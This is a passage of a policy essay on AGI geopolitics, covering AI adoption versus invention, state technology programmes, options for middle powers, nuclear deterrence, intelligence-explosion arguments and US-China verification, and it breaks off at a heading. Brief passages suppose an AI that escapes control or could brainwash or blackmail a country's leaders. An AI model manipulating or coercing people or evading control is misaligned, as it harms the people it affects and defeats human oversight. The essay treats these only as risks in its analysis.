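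Even this small programme has an opportunity cost. IFP, a Washington think tank, found that most of the Energy Department's early money for Genesis came from its regular budget. The department's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $7.1 billion for the Office of Science, its main funder of basic research, down from $8.25 billion in 2026. Darío Gil, who runs Genesis, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). He may be right about the money so far, but if Congress accepts the cut, a growing AI programme will have to displace other science.

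### Spreading a technology or inventing it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, makes the historical case for adoption in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He thinks countries gain more from general-purpose technologies, which improve production in many industries at once, than from dominating a new industry early and collecting most of its profits. Many accounts of how technology makes countries powerful focus on that early dominance. The gains from general-purpose technologies take decades to appear, because firms have to reorganise around them, and the country that spreads them most widely benefits most.

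Ding's first case is Britain, which led the first industrial revolution although France had stronger institutions for teaching science. He credits the spread of iron machinery, which depended on mechanics and practical engineers. In the late nineteenth century Germany dominated synthetic dyes, a major science-based industry, but the United States became the leading economy after spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories. In the 1980s Japan beat American companies in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many people expected its economy to overtake America's. It didn't, and Ding argues this was because computers spread more widely through American industry, helped by universities that trained large numbers of people to use them.

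Three cases are too few to establish a general rule, and in each the country that came out ahead was already close to the technological frontier. They are good evidence against chasing a single glamorous industry. They provide less evidence about countries that adopt technology without inventing any, and none involved a technology that its owner could switch off remotely.

AGI could also be an exception because it might help businesses adopt it. In Ding's history, adoption is limited by a shortage of people who can fit a new technology to a particular business, and AGI would by definition be able to do that job. A small manufacturer with no software engineers could ask the system to study its records and reorganise its ordering. If that worked, adoption might take a few years instead of decades, and the country with the best models and the most computing power might also adopt fastest.

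Today's systems don't yet support this objection. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Even if a system met that standard, some obstacles would remain. A hospital, for example, would still have to settle who is liable for the system's mistakes.

A good test of Ding's argument would be whether small firms without technical staff start to gain as much from AI as large ones. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025, reissued May 2026), a study from RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, reports that 41% of large companies in the EU used AI in 2024, but only 11% of small ones did. If that gap closed quickly without public help, Ding's argument would lose much of its force for AGI.

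For now, adoption looks like the better use of an extra public dollar. Ding recommends training many more people to install and adapt AI, setting up bodies to help smaller firms, agreeing on common standards, and giving firms reliable access to cloud computing and data. Employers tend to spend too little on training because trained workers can leave, so public funding can help. Governments also run schools, tax offices and armies, which no company can reorganise for them.

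Adoption money can also be wasted, for example on grants for software that firms were about to buy anyway. The EU's Apply AI strategy puts €1 billion into adoption in 11 sectors and relies on about 250 advice centres for smaller firms. Negele and colleagues note that it concentrates on helping firms deploy AI and does less to address deeper obstacles.

### Two state bets on technology

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year national programme to build computers that would reason, converse and draw on expert knowledge. The ministry and its industry partners decided at the start to write programs as statements in formal logic and run them on specialised machines with many processors working in parallel. The project cost more than $400 million and produced working prototypes, but hardly anyone wanted to buy them. Ordinary chips had improved so quickly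 that the specialised hardware lost its advantage, and by the end the ministry was giving the software away.

Japan's announcement of the project alarmed other governments. The United States and Britain set up large computing programmes partly in response, years before anyone knew whether the Japanese approach worked.

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, began in May 2020 and had two authorised vaccines by December. It backed six main candidates that used three methods, so it could succeed even if several failed. The government also paid for factories before the trials had finished. Companies would have been reluctant to do this themselves because most of that capacity might prove useless. Pfizer took no federal development money, but the government agreed to buy 100 million doses for almost $2 billion if its vaccine worked.

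Warp Speed officials could use clinical trials to choose the winner, whereas the Japanese ministry committed to one design before anyone could test it. Warp Speed also had a guaranteed buyer and could build on years of earlier vaccine research. The Fifth Generation project had to make scientific breakthroughs and then find customers.

The Congressional Research Service reached a similar conclusion when it compared the Manhattan and Apollo programmes with federal energy research. Energy research cost more than either programme, at $118 billion over 35 years in 2008 dollars, but it had several conflicting goals and relied on private buyers. One of its best-known disappointments, the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, supported large projects that industry considered too risky. It closed in 1986 after energy prices fell and it ran into environmental and administrative problems.

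By these standards, a public programme to build AGI looks like a poor investment. There is no agreed test for AGI, the best technical route is uncertain, and private customers are already paying for progress. Genesis resembles energy research more than it does Apollo. GovConWire, a trade publication, counts 278 Energy Department projects, with universities leading 168 and national laboratories 87.

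Laye's proposed Warp Speed for AI would set definitions and tests, coordinate computing power, fund a few ambitious projects and protect laboratories from spies. He was certain that within a year it could produce an AI capable of making ten years' research progress in one year. Operation Warp Speed does not support that timetable, because the vaccine developers already had the virus's genetic sequence when they started. A closer equivalent to Operation Warp Speed would be a government promise to buy a large quantity of AI services from any company whose model passed a demanding security and safety test, with nothing to pay if every model failed.

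### Countries that cannot lead

Most governments can't seriously consider racing the United States or China. Even the EU, with a GDP of about €18 trillion, has only about 5% of the world's AI computing power, compared with 75% in the United States and 14% in China. These shares are approximate because Negele and colleagues took them from incomplete data on supercomputers, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. EU start-ups also attracted only about 6% of global investment in AI start-ups in the first half of 2024, and European industry paid 158% more for electricity than American industry in 2023.

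These governments can buy access to foreign systems, specialise in part of the supply chain, pool resources in a joint laboratory, or press for rules that bind the countries in front. Recent decisions mix these options:

| Government | Decision | What it mainly buys |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | A 2025 deal that could allow imports of up to 500,000 advanced chips a year | Access |
| Britain | Up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, and £240 million more for the AI Security Institute | Some domestic capacity, and knowledge of frontier models |
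| EU | Up to five "gigafactories" with about 500,000 chips between them by 2027–28 | Shared computing power |
| South Korea | Five teams chosen in August 2025 to compete to build national models | A domestic alternative |
| India | About $1.25 billion over five years, approved in March 2024 | Cheaper computing for local developers |
| Japan | Subsidies for Rapidus, a chipmaker founded in 2022 | A place in the supply chain |

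Buying access is the cheapest option and brings most of the economic benefit, as long as the supplier doesn't cut it off. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced limits on chip sales that covered 18 EU countries. The Trump administration dropped them, but its June 2026 order to Anthropic showed that the US government could also cut foreigners off from a model. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns of a less visible risk, that American laboratories will keep their most advanced systems private and even allied governments won't be able to tell how close AGI is.

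A country that buys AI from abroad can bargain for better terms. In return for American chips, the United Arab Emirates agreed to invest in data centres of comparable scale in the United States and align its security standards with US standards. It gets an enormous computing site but becomes more dependent on US government approval. Negele and colleagues suggest that Europe would probably need full control of AI for its armed forces, intelligence services and critical infrastructure, but could accept foreign suppliers elsewhere if they offered credible guarantees. Open models are a useful fallback because nobody can remotely disable a copy running on a country's own machines.

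Specialising in part of the AI supply chain brings in money whoever wins the race. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix supply about 70% of the world's DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). They also dominate the faster memory that AI chips need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Each machine's laser system has 457,329 parts, and Nikon and Canon both spent billions trying to build a rival machine and failed.

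Turning such a position into political power is harder. ASML relies on an American laser division, and the US claims legal authority to control exports of foreign equipment that contains American technology. Europe also depends on the United States for defence and cloud computing, so a threat to withhold machines could do Europe more harm than good. Using the monopoly against China would invite retaliation and encourage Chinese firms to replace ASML sooner. The Dutch government has already blocked sales of the most advanced machines to China under American pressure, which suggests that other countries can use a chokepoint by putting pressure on the country that owns it.

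A joint laboratory could, in theory, compete. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. That is about 0.2% of the EU's GDP, and the share would be smaller if Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea shared the cost. But Anthropic's computing costs are growing about fourfold a year. If that continued for another year, matching them would take about 0.8% of EU GDP, the share of American GDP that went to NASA at its peak.

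Staying a year behind the frontier would be far cheaper than keeping up with it. Anthropic's computing bill a year ago was roughly a quarter of today's, and if better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year, copying last year's performance might take a twelfth of today's spending, or $3 billion to $4 billion. This estimate is crude because the bill includes the cost of serving customers, and a new laboratory would also have to recruit scarce researchers. But it suggests that a group of medium-sized countries could afford a respectable fallback, even if it couldn't afford to lead the field.

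The political obstacles may be harder to overcome than the financial ones. EU countries must agree unanimously on some of the budget and tax measures involved, and Hungary once used its veto to hold up €18 billion of aid to Ukraine. New data centres in Europe take about 48 months to get approval. By November 2025, the European Commission and a Franco-German summit had each announced a separate "Frontier AI Initiative", neither with a published budget.

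Rules cost a government much less. The EU has about 440 million consumers, and companies often apply its standards worldwide to avoid building separate products, a tendency known as the Brussels effect. Most leading AI companies have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Rules can make foreign models safer, but they don't guarantee Europeans access to them. A company can hold a product back from Europe, and it has more reason to do so if the rules become unpredictable or the European market becomes less important.

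A government needs to understand frontier AI before it can bargain over access or write sensible rules, and even a modest budget can improve that understanding considerably. Britain's institute has extensive access to leading American models for testing. The EU's AI Office started with €46 million, less than half the British institute's funding, although it has far more legal power and covers a much larger population. Europe could also develop the inspection technology that an agreement between Washington and Beijing would need, which might give it more influence than building another model a year behind the frontier.

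Negele and colleagues do not choose among these options for Europe. They want the president of the European Commission to order a report on preparing for AGI, ideally within six months, because spending hundreds of billions of euros on data centres could be wasteful if the technology changed direction. Their model is Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. A year after Draghi delivered it, the EU had fully carried out 43 of its 383 recommendations.

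## Whether the first state to build AGI would gain a decisive and lasting advantage

Staying a year behind the frontier is safe only if the leading country can't use that year to dominate everyone else. Supporters of racing think it could, because they expect AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage. To gain one, a country would have to get well ahead in AI, turn its lead into economic and military power, find a way around its rivals' nuclear weapons, and do all this before they caught up.

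### What a six-month lead amounts to

METR's November figures can be used to make a rough estimate of the size of a lead. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a country that is *m* months ahead has a horizon 2^(*m*/3.6) times as long as its rival's. A six-month lead makes the horizon about 3.2 times as long, a one-year lead about 10 times and a two-year lead about 100 times.

These factors are a poor guide to power. Under the simplifying assumption that a model is equally likely to go wrong at any moment in a task, a leader with a 27-hour horizon would finish 97% of one-hour tasks, and a rival a year behind, with a 2.7-hour horizon, would finish 77%. On a 27-hour task, the leader would succeed half the time and the rival about once in a thousand attempts. A year's lead could give an enormous advantage on long jobs that a model must do alone, but a fairly modest one on work that people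 can split into short pieces and check.

Toby Ord of Oxford University raises a more basic objection in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He likens the time horizon to the mean time between failures, which engineers use to rate machines. A model with an infinite horizon would never fail at the kinds of task METR sets, but it might still be bad at learning on the job or having original ideas.

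Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have gained Elo rating points at a roughly steady rate. Because Elo is a logarithmic scale, each equal gain multiplies a program's odds of beating a given opponent by the same factor, so those odds have grown roughly exponentially. Neither measure shows what a country could do with a better model.

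### Turning better AI into power

Jacob Stokes's August 2026 study for CNAS assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and describes five ways it could shift power between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- downstream political effects

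A country could also lose power through these mechanisms. If it lost control of its AGI, or if its society fell apart as jobs disappeared, it could end up weaker than the rival it had beaten to AGI. Stokes concludes that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", and that it would not automatically bring wealth either. He calls his method informed speculation, and it is hard to see how anyone could do much better before AGI exists. He also warns that AGI might arrive gradually or without outsiders noticing, so there might be no clear period when only one country had it.

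The history of electricity provides some evidence on how long the conversion takes. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) studies how electricity changed armies and navies in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Engineers had the dynamo by 1866 and the transformer by 1886, but electricity took many decades to spread through communications, fortifications, transport and weapon controls. Part of the military benefit was indirect, because electrified factories could produce more.

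Ding and Dafoe also found that inventing a clever application wasn't enough. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but it had a weak electrical industry and fell behind Britain in electrifying its forces. It kept pace with Britain in submarines, a narrower technology that depended less on the wider economy. This helps rule out the explanation that the Russian military was just bad at adopting new technology.

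Ding and Dafoe's findings suggest that a sudden, decisive advantage is less likely but a lasting lead is more likely. Some scholars expect AI to narrow military gaps because civilian companies develop it and it will spread quickly. Ding and Dafoe expect it to reinforce the existing balance if the strongest militaries can also draw on the strongest AI industries. The United States would then gain an advantage gradually through the breadth of its industry, and the exact date it reached AGI would matter little. One case study can't establish a general rule, though, and AGI might speed up its own adoption by armies, as it might in civilian firms.

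James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed a chapter to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would remove the main delays. Even if AGI designed a brilliant drone swarm, someone would still have to build the factories, and the armed forces would have to settle thousands of details on which their branches disagree. Fearon suspects the largest military gains will go to whichever country uses AGI to make its arms industry radically more efficient, a change he thinks depends more on government and society than on AI.

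Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* is similarly cautious about AGI in military command, arguing that political and military realities limit the value of its decisions, even though they could be better than people's and would certainly be faster.

Aschenbrenner thinks scale would overcome such friction. *Situational Awareness* suggests that automated labour could raise growth to tens of percent a year, and that the leaders' GDP would dwarf everyone else's within a decade. If two economies started level and one grew by 30% a year while the other grew by 3%, the first would be ten times as large after ten years. But if the second also reached 30% growth two years later, the first would be only about 60% larger. Aschenbrenner's result therefore requires the rival to go without AGI for most of the decade.

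### Could AGI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Even an economy ten times as large wouldn't allow one nuclear power to conquer another safely. North Korea has a tiny economy, and its population is 7% of the United States' and 2% of China's, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Fearon, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, explains that nuclear weapons let a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. AGI could remove that threat only by making possible either a first strike that destroyed all the enemy's nuclear weapons or a near-perfect defence. Fearon considers both unlikely, even with superintelligence.

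In a first strike, the attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously. Suppose the target has ten missile submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of sinking each one. The chance of sinking all ten is 60%. At 99% each it rises to 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten risk that at least one submarine survives to retaliate against the attacker's cities.

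The chances might not be independent, since a new sensor could reveal all the submarines or none of them. The attacker could test such a sensor by tracking submarines in peacetime, but it could never rehearse the whole attack. Edward Geist, whose work Fearon cites, goes further and argues that combining the sensor data needed to locate every weapon may be computationally intractable, even for a quantum computer.

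A rival can also make the job harder, often without having AGI itself. Fearon suggests countermeasures to each of the main threats:

| What AGI might help an attacker do | How a rival could respond |
|---|---|
| Find submarines in the open ocean | Use decoys, or keep submarines in lakes such as Baikal or Qinghai |
| Break into nuclear command systems | Cut them off from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes |
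| Shoot down most missiles | Build more missiles, add decoys, or use hypersonic missiles that change course at random |
| Build a perfect missile shield | Use underwater drones, or smuggle small nuclear bombs into the attacker's country beforehand |

Some of this is already happening. Apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences, Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances on its own. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields, which shows how hard it is to keep weapons out of a large country.

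These countermeasures are convincing if the rival has time to adopt them. If the leader squeezed decades of weapons research into two or three years, as Aschenbrenner expects, the rival might have to prepare before it knew what it was facing. Smuggling bombs might be quick, but the world would be much more dangerous if nuclear powers hid them in each other's cities. Fear of a disarming strike could also provoke a preventive attack, even if the strike would have failed. Fearon admits he has no good answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, though he thinks nuclear deterrence would then be among the lesser worries.

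Even if nuclear deterrence kept the first state with AGI from dominating every rival, that state could still gain a great deal. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. Better conventional weapons could help a state with AGI defeat countries without nuclear weapons, or seize territory that a nuclear rival cared less about. For example, China might use better targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. However, Fearon guesses that AGI would favour defenders overall, because attackers have to cross open ground.

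A leader might also dominate without fighting. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a country with a temporary technological lead could build solar farms on the high seas and later claim resources in space. The Earth intercepts about half a billionth of the Sun's output, so industry in space could eventually grow far larger than all industry on Earth. Nuclear threats might not prevent this, because no single step would seem worth a nuclear war. But a country would need far more than a few months to get that far ahead.

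### How quickly rivals could catch up

Rivals can shorten a lead through distillation, a form of copying in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The practice is common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models.

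Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents, which show developers using increasingly sophisticated methods. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If Washington is right, the United States could widen its lead considerably by restricting access to its models.

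The copying extends to defence. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a review of more than 80 papers and patents, found that researchers were using outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Reuters adds that distillation could weaken American limits on chip sales, because Chinese developers can build on abilities that American companies have already paid to develop.

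However, distillation requires access to the stronger model. A laboratory could prevent rivals from distilling its best model by keeping it private, but it would also give up revenue. A developer that only copied others would always be behind them.

Stealing a model's weights would do more damage, because the thief would get the whole model at once, even if its owner had never released it. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI technology if China gets it first. If the United States could do that, China presumably could too. But a thief would still need chips to run the model, and the United States has roughly five times as much AI computing power as China. If both had the same model, the United States could run about five times as many copies. Those copies could also help it build a successor sooner, so a theft might shorten the American lead without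 ending it.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, limit how far most countries can fall behind. The best are Chinese and are some months behind the strongest public American models. The real gap is wider, because the leading laboratories have stronger models they haven't released. Even so, a gap of months is very short compared with the decades electricity took to change armies. Unless AGI changes armies much faster than electricity did, a rival could have its own AGI long before the leader had re-equipped its forces.

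A lead could still reinforce itself without a dramatic breakthrough. RAND has modelled two economies in which better technology leads to wider use, experience from that use improves the technology further, and the profits pay for more hardware. The researchers vary how fast investment grows and how much a shortage of hardware limits use. In a model like this, a follower that can copy software but can't get enough chips could stay behind for a long time.

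### Could an intelligence explosion make a small lead decisive?

Supporters of racing can reply that today's pace of progress is the wrong guide, because if AI took over AI research, the leader might advance faster than its rivals could copy it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use two economies on the same growth path, one a period ahead of the other, to show how a fixed head start can produce a widening lead. If the follower's size after *t* periods is e^(*t*²), the leader is e^(2*t* + 1) times as large, or about 20 times after one period and 150 times after two. The ratio would stay the same under ordinary exponential growth, but here it rises because the growth rate is increasing.

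For software progress to accelerate in this way, each doubling of research effort must at least double software performance, many times in a row. Most inventions don't come close. The photocopier saved time for the people at Xerox designing better photocopiers, but the effect ended almost immediately. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates that software research generally produces the necessary returns, and they put the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even. They also see plenty of room for improvement, since they estimate very roughly that language models learn 100,000 times less efficiently than people do.

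The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this kind of forecast needs much better evidence. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives five reasons to doubt that AI will rapidly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people:

- Such an extraordinary claim needs correspondingly strong evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on them.
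- Bottlenecks can hold back AI research, as they can the wider economy. If nine-tenths of the process became instantaneous, the whole would be only ten times as fast.
- Energy, capital and the laws of physics impose limits.
- Exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance at tasks such as chess, Go and weather prediction.

The argument from chess and Go is weak, because ratings in both games are logarithmic, so steady gains can equally count as exponential progress. Declining research productivity is a more serious problem, but MacAskill and Moorhouse take it into account when they ask whether returns are high enough. Bottlenecks are good evidence against unlimited acceleration, but a tenfold speed-up could still matter a great deal, because a six-month lead would then be worth five years of progress at today's pace.

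*Rebooting the Singularity* draws a related distinction between strong and weak versions of the hypothesis, and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and almost as worrying for AI safety. Whether a weaker intelligence explosion would let the leading state overcome nuclear deterrence is a separate question that depends largely on how long that state stays ahead.

Ord focuses on the generation time, the time it takes to complete one cycle of AI improving AI. He discusses a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers run on the computers they improve. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord shows that this is impossible if the generation time has any minimum above zero, however much AI improves in each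 generation. He thinks such a minimum is very likely, because developing a better way to train models takes months and replacing today's chip-printing technology could take decades.

Ord therefore considers it plausible that progress would accelerate as AI took over the research, settle at a fast but steady rate, and eventually level off. Suppose a rival follows the same path six months behind. If capability on some agreed measure doubles every 3.6 months, the leader is 3.2 times as capable as the rival. If automation shortens the doubling time to one month, the same six-month lead makes it 64 times as capable. Once the leader levels off, the rival catches up within six months if it can reach the same level and the leader hasn't stopped it.

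An explosion of this kind would give the leader an enormous advantage for a limited time. The leader might design new weapons within weeks, but it would need factories to build them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think automated industry could eventually double its output every few years or even months, but they expect a fairly gradual start because people would have to help build the first capable robots. If the lead lasted only months, the leader would probably have to rely on something it could use almost immediately, such as a cyberattack on nuclear command systems. Fearon thinks the effects of such an attack would probably be temporary, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government that controlled them.

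A decisive advantage is therefore possible, but reaching AGI a few months early probably wouldn't be enough. The leader would need an intelligence explosion that its rivals couldn't soon match, and a way to turn the results into usable power before they caught up.

### What would settle it

The most useful evidence would be whether generation times are falling. Ord suggests that governments require frontier laboratories to report them, particularly for the main stages of training. A fall from months to days would greatly strengthen the case that small leads can become large. A rising growth rate alone would be harder to interpret, because AI that improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after could still be on a path that never became infinitely steep.

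*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) adds that a large gain in one generation of AI does not necessarily make the next arrive sooner. It recommends measuring the time and resources each generation takes and whether the gains carry over to other fields. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, AI companies already report that AI is speeding up their research, but researchers have no agreed way to measure how much of the work AI has taken over.

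Governments should also watch how long followers take to match each new frontier model, including models that laboratories use privately before release. If that delay grew as the leaders automated more of their research, their leads would be compounding. If Chinese developers stayed only a few months behind after losing access to American models, distillation would matter less than the US government believes.

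How long armed forces take to widely adopt new AI capabilities would show whether Ding and Dafoe's history still applies. If new systems went from design to mass production in months, a short lead would be much more valuable. The clearest sign of a threat to nuclear deterrence would be a navy that could continuously track all of a rival's missile submarines. Governments would try to keep such a breakthrough secret, but rivals that suspected one might move their submarines, build decoys or develop new ways to deliver nuclear weapons.

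## Whether China is racing, and whether mutual restraint could hold

Rushing to build AGI first is worthwhile only if someone else might get there first, and China is the only realistic candidate. Those who make the security case assume that China is already racing or soon will be. Critics reply that China isn't racing, and that an American crash programme could persuade its leaders to start.

### What Beijing is trying to build

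In an August 2026 study for CNAS, Jacob Stokes examined whether China is racing toward AGI. He considered four interpretations of Chinese activity and concluded that China's approach is probably a messy mix of all four. He thinks AGI is rising on Beijing's list of AI priorities but isn't the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never become one.

Official Chinese plans mostly fit that description. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan. The plan's main targets are for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and it sets no date for AGI. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a round-up of the think tank's work on China, quotes its researcher Ruby Scanlon saying that the government was "really pushing this diffusion agenda".

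People who believe China is racing can also point to April 2023, when the Politburo, a small group of top Communist Party leaders, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, which was five months old at the time. The term "super intelligence" in American documents is now ambiguous in the same way.

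China also has public institutes that explicitly work on AGI. The best known is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2020 under Zhu Songchun, a computer scientist who had spent much of his career in the United States. In 2023 Zhu urged the government to treat AGI as today's equivalent of "two bombs, one satellite", the programme under which Mao's China built nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite. More than a year later, the Review Commission proposed a similar American effort, modelled on the Manhattan Project. As far as the public record shows, neither government followed the advice.

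The Commission's members believed a race was under way. One of them, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters in November 2024 that China was "racing towards AGI". But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues in *The most dangerous fiction* that neither China's rhetoric nor its investment shows a race for AGI.

China's state investment in AI is hard to measure because provinces, cities and state banks all contribute. One part with a clear figure is the national AI fund, which Beijing set up in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spend that much on capital projects every four days.

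China's chip purchases may be more revealing. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on the "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced AI chip China can buy under licence. Bessent linked this to China's effort to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. A government that expected the first country with AGI to rule the world would presumably buy every good chip it could. Beijing seems to care more about not depending on American suppliers, which makes sense in a long competition but not in a short race to AGI.

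Chinese companies may still be pursuing AGI, as Alibaba's roadmap to superintelligence suggests. A secret state programme is also possible, but it would have to draw on the roughly 14% of the world's AI computing power that China has for all purposes. On the public evidence, companies in both countries are pursuing AGI, and both governments help them without having made it the national goal.

Some of the dangers of Chinese AI don't depend on whether China is racing. Daniel Remler of CNAS argues that Washington should measure the absolute risks of Chinese AI instead of asking who is ahead. If hackers use a Chinese model to attack American hospitals, it makes little difference whether its developer was aiming at AGI.

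### How a precaution can start a race

The American chip controls illustrate the security dilemma, in which one side's precaution looks like a threat to the other. Paul Triolo recounts in The Cairo Review that Huawei began rebuilding a Chinese chip supply chain in response, and Beijing retaliated by banning exports of critical minerals. Each government could call its own measures defensive, but American officials could see China's response as a rival mobilising its industry, and Chinese officials could see the controls as an attempt to keep China permanently behind.

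Triolo fears that talk of a decisive advantage has made the AI arms race self-fulfilling. Katzke and Futerman make a similar point about Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991". China's leaders see 1991, which Americans remember as a good end to the Cold War, as the year the other great Communist power collapsed. A plan to make that outcome permanent gives them an obvious reason to interfere.

The American habit of calling all AI "super intelligence" could cause a similar problem. A Chinese analyst who missed the legal definition might reasonably report that Washington had started trying to build AI far beyond human ability.

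Neither side can easily check whether its fears are justified. Rendall and colleagues observe that assessments of what AI can do are often wrong, so two governments could study the same models and disagree about who was ahead, and in a crisis both might expect to win.

A national AGI effort would probably make the dilemma worse, because it would remove an ambiguity that now helps keep the peace. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a general technological lead, which American governments have long wanted, from a project to build superintelligence. A country can finance chip factories, research and adoption without threatening anyone's survival. But if it announces a funded programme to build superintelligence, which the programme's own advocates say will neutralise other countries' nuclear weapons, those countries have to take the claim seriously.

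So far there is little evidence that American announcements drive Chinese policy. The White House published *Winning the Race* in July 2025, and a month later Beijing published a plan about AI adoption, which suggests that rhetoric alone does not start a race for AGI. But this is weak evidence, because officials must have been drafting the Chinese plan for months, and a slogan is much less alarming than a data centre guarded by soldiers.

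CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) rejects this line of thought. It describes the race as "unavoidably already underway" and advises Washington to extend its lead as far as it can, because near-equality with an uncooperative China would produce a race to the bottom on standards. It rates the prospects for US-Chinese cooperation as low on military AI and medium-low on catastrophic risks. But it treats competition in AI as one race, whereas Stokes's later study for the same think tank separates competition in AI generally from the pursuit of AGI. Only the latter would justify a crash programme to reach AGI first.

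### What inspectors could check

Arms control is easiest when a weapon looks different from civilian goods and sits apart from the rest of the economy, as a missile silo does. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI meets neither condition and lies in an arms-control "dead zone". Armies and businesses use similar systems, so inspectors looking for the military ones would have to look through a country's military and commercial secrets.

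Katzke and Futerman, by contrast, think governments could verify an agreement not to build superintelligence, because a project to build it would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not be part of the wider economy.

Both views could be right, because they concern different kinds of AGI project. Inspectors could probably identify a guarded site with a million chips and no customers. But companies are currently working towards AGI through commercial products, in data centres that also serve the public. Verification would therefore work better for the kind of national project Aschenbrenner wants than for the private route that both countries are following.

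| What an agreement might limit | Why inspectors could check it | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Few factories can make them, so governments could register each one | Smuggled chips, old stockpiles and unreported Chinese production |
| Large data centres | They need huge amounts of power and cooling, and satellites can see them | What the computers inside are doing |
| Large training runs | Owners could show records of how they used their chips | Runs split between sites, or disguised as ordinary customer service |
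| Research ideas and copied models | There is very little to see | Almost everything |

Limits on hardware also weaken over time. Berg and Ho's imagined national project would need 7.4 gigawatts of power. If better algorithms keep making models three times as efficient each year, the same result would take about 0.27 gigawatts after three years and 0.03 after five. By then the project would fit in an ordinary data centre. An agreement could slow this by restricting research on algorithms, but such research is the hardest part to inspect. Zhu's institute is working on methods that learn from small amounts of data. If those methods succeeded, a limit on very large training runs might not cover them at all.

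Another difficulty is that Chinese companies rent computing power in other countries, which is why the US Commerce Department moved in November 2026 to restrict their access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Inspectors who counted only the chips in China would miss the ones abroad, so the countries that host the data centres would have to join any agreement.

Even imperfect inspections can change a government's decision to race. Suppose a government thinks there is a 90% chance that its rival is cheating, and inspections would catch four cheats in five without false alarms. After a clean inspection, the chance of cheating falls to 64%. If the government started at 50%, it would fall to 17%. The drop from 90% to 64% is enough to change the decision in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, where racing makes sense only if the rival is more than 89% likely to race. A clean inspection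 would not reassure a government that prefers winning the race to sharing AGI.

However, the access that lets inspectors confirm what a data centre is doing might also help them steal its models or find its weak points. Governments that fear sabotage will be the least willing to allow inspections.

Vaynman and Volpe propose a more modest arrangement, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would make military AI recognisable, for example with special hardware or watermarks that outsiders could verify. Companies would have a commercial reason to join, because members could sell to governments and companies that stayed out might lose access to valuable markets. Making military AI recognisable could prevent some military accidents and misunderstandings, but it would do much less about AGI, because people can lose control of a civilian system too.

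### What Trump and Xi have agreed

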